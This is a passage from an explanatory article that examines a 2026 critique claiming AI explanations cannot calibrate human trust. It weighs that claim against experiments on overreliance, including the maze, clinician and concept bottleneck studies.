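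Trust did not become noticeably better calibrated over the 15 cases, although the statistical models meant to test this directly did not produce reliable results. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to discover when the classifier was wrong. They also did not decide whether to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

### The argument that explanations cannot calibrate trust

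In a February 2026 critique, Afroogh and colleagues list the idea that explanations can calibrate trust to an AI's actual performance as one of five false assumptions behind explainable AI. They argue that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content, so an explanation raises their trust whether the AI's advice is right or wrong. They recommend replacing such explanations with checks by qualified experts and with prompts such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?"

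Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument requires. They cite a finding that people did best when the AI was wrong in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which matches how Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the carbohydrate experiment. That experiment compared ways of presenting explanations, and everyone who received the AI's advice could also see an explanation, so it cannot show that adding one increased overreliance. Forcing reduced overreliance while the content of the explanation stayed the same, so the presence of an explanation does not by itself determine how much people defer to the AI.

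The critique also cites a study of 457 clinicians, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations therefore did not protect the clinicians from bad advice. But this figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations lowered accuracy further.

The maze experiments are the clearest evidence against the general claim. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation made errors easy to see, and written directions did not make them more trusting. The concept bottleneck experiments by Bogani and colleagues also suggest that people pay attention to an explanation's content. In the email task, seeing the concepts helped people catch the model's errors. In the bird task, people were far more likely to change a concept the model got wrong than one it got right.

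Afroogh and colleagues' argument depends on how people react to explanations, and a user cannot tell from a list on a screen how the system produced it. If people respond to the content of a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a model that nobody can inspect, they could also respond to the content of a concept bottleneck model's explanation, which lists the concepts the model uses to compute its label. This applies even if they criticise only post-hoc explanations. Afroogh and colleagues also cite cases in which detailed explanations alerted people to a system's limitations and reduced their trust.

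Heatmaps and fluent text often give a user no practical way to tell whether a bird's label is right, so she may rely on her impression that the system is competent. Expert certification would not solve this problem. Afroogh and colleagues compare it to the testing of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Testing can establish how often a classifier is right, but the user still has to decide whether the label on her own photograph is wrong.
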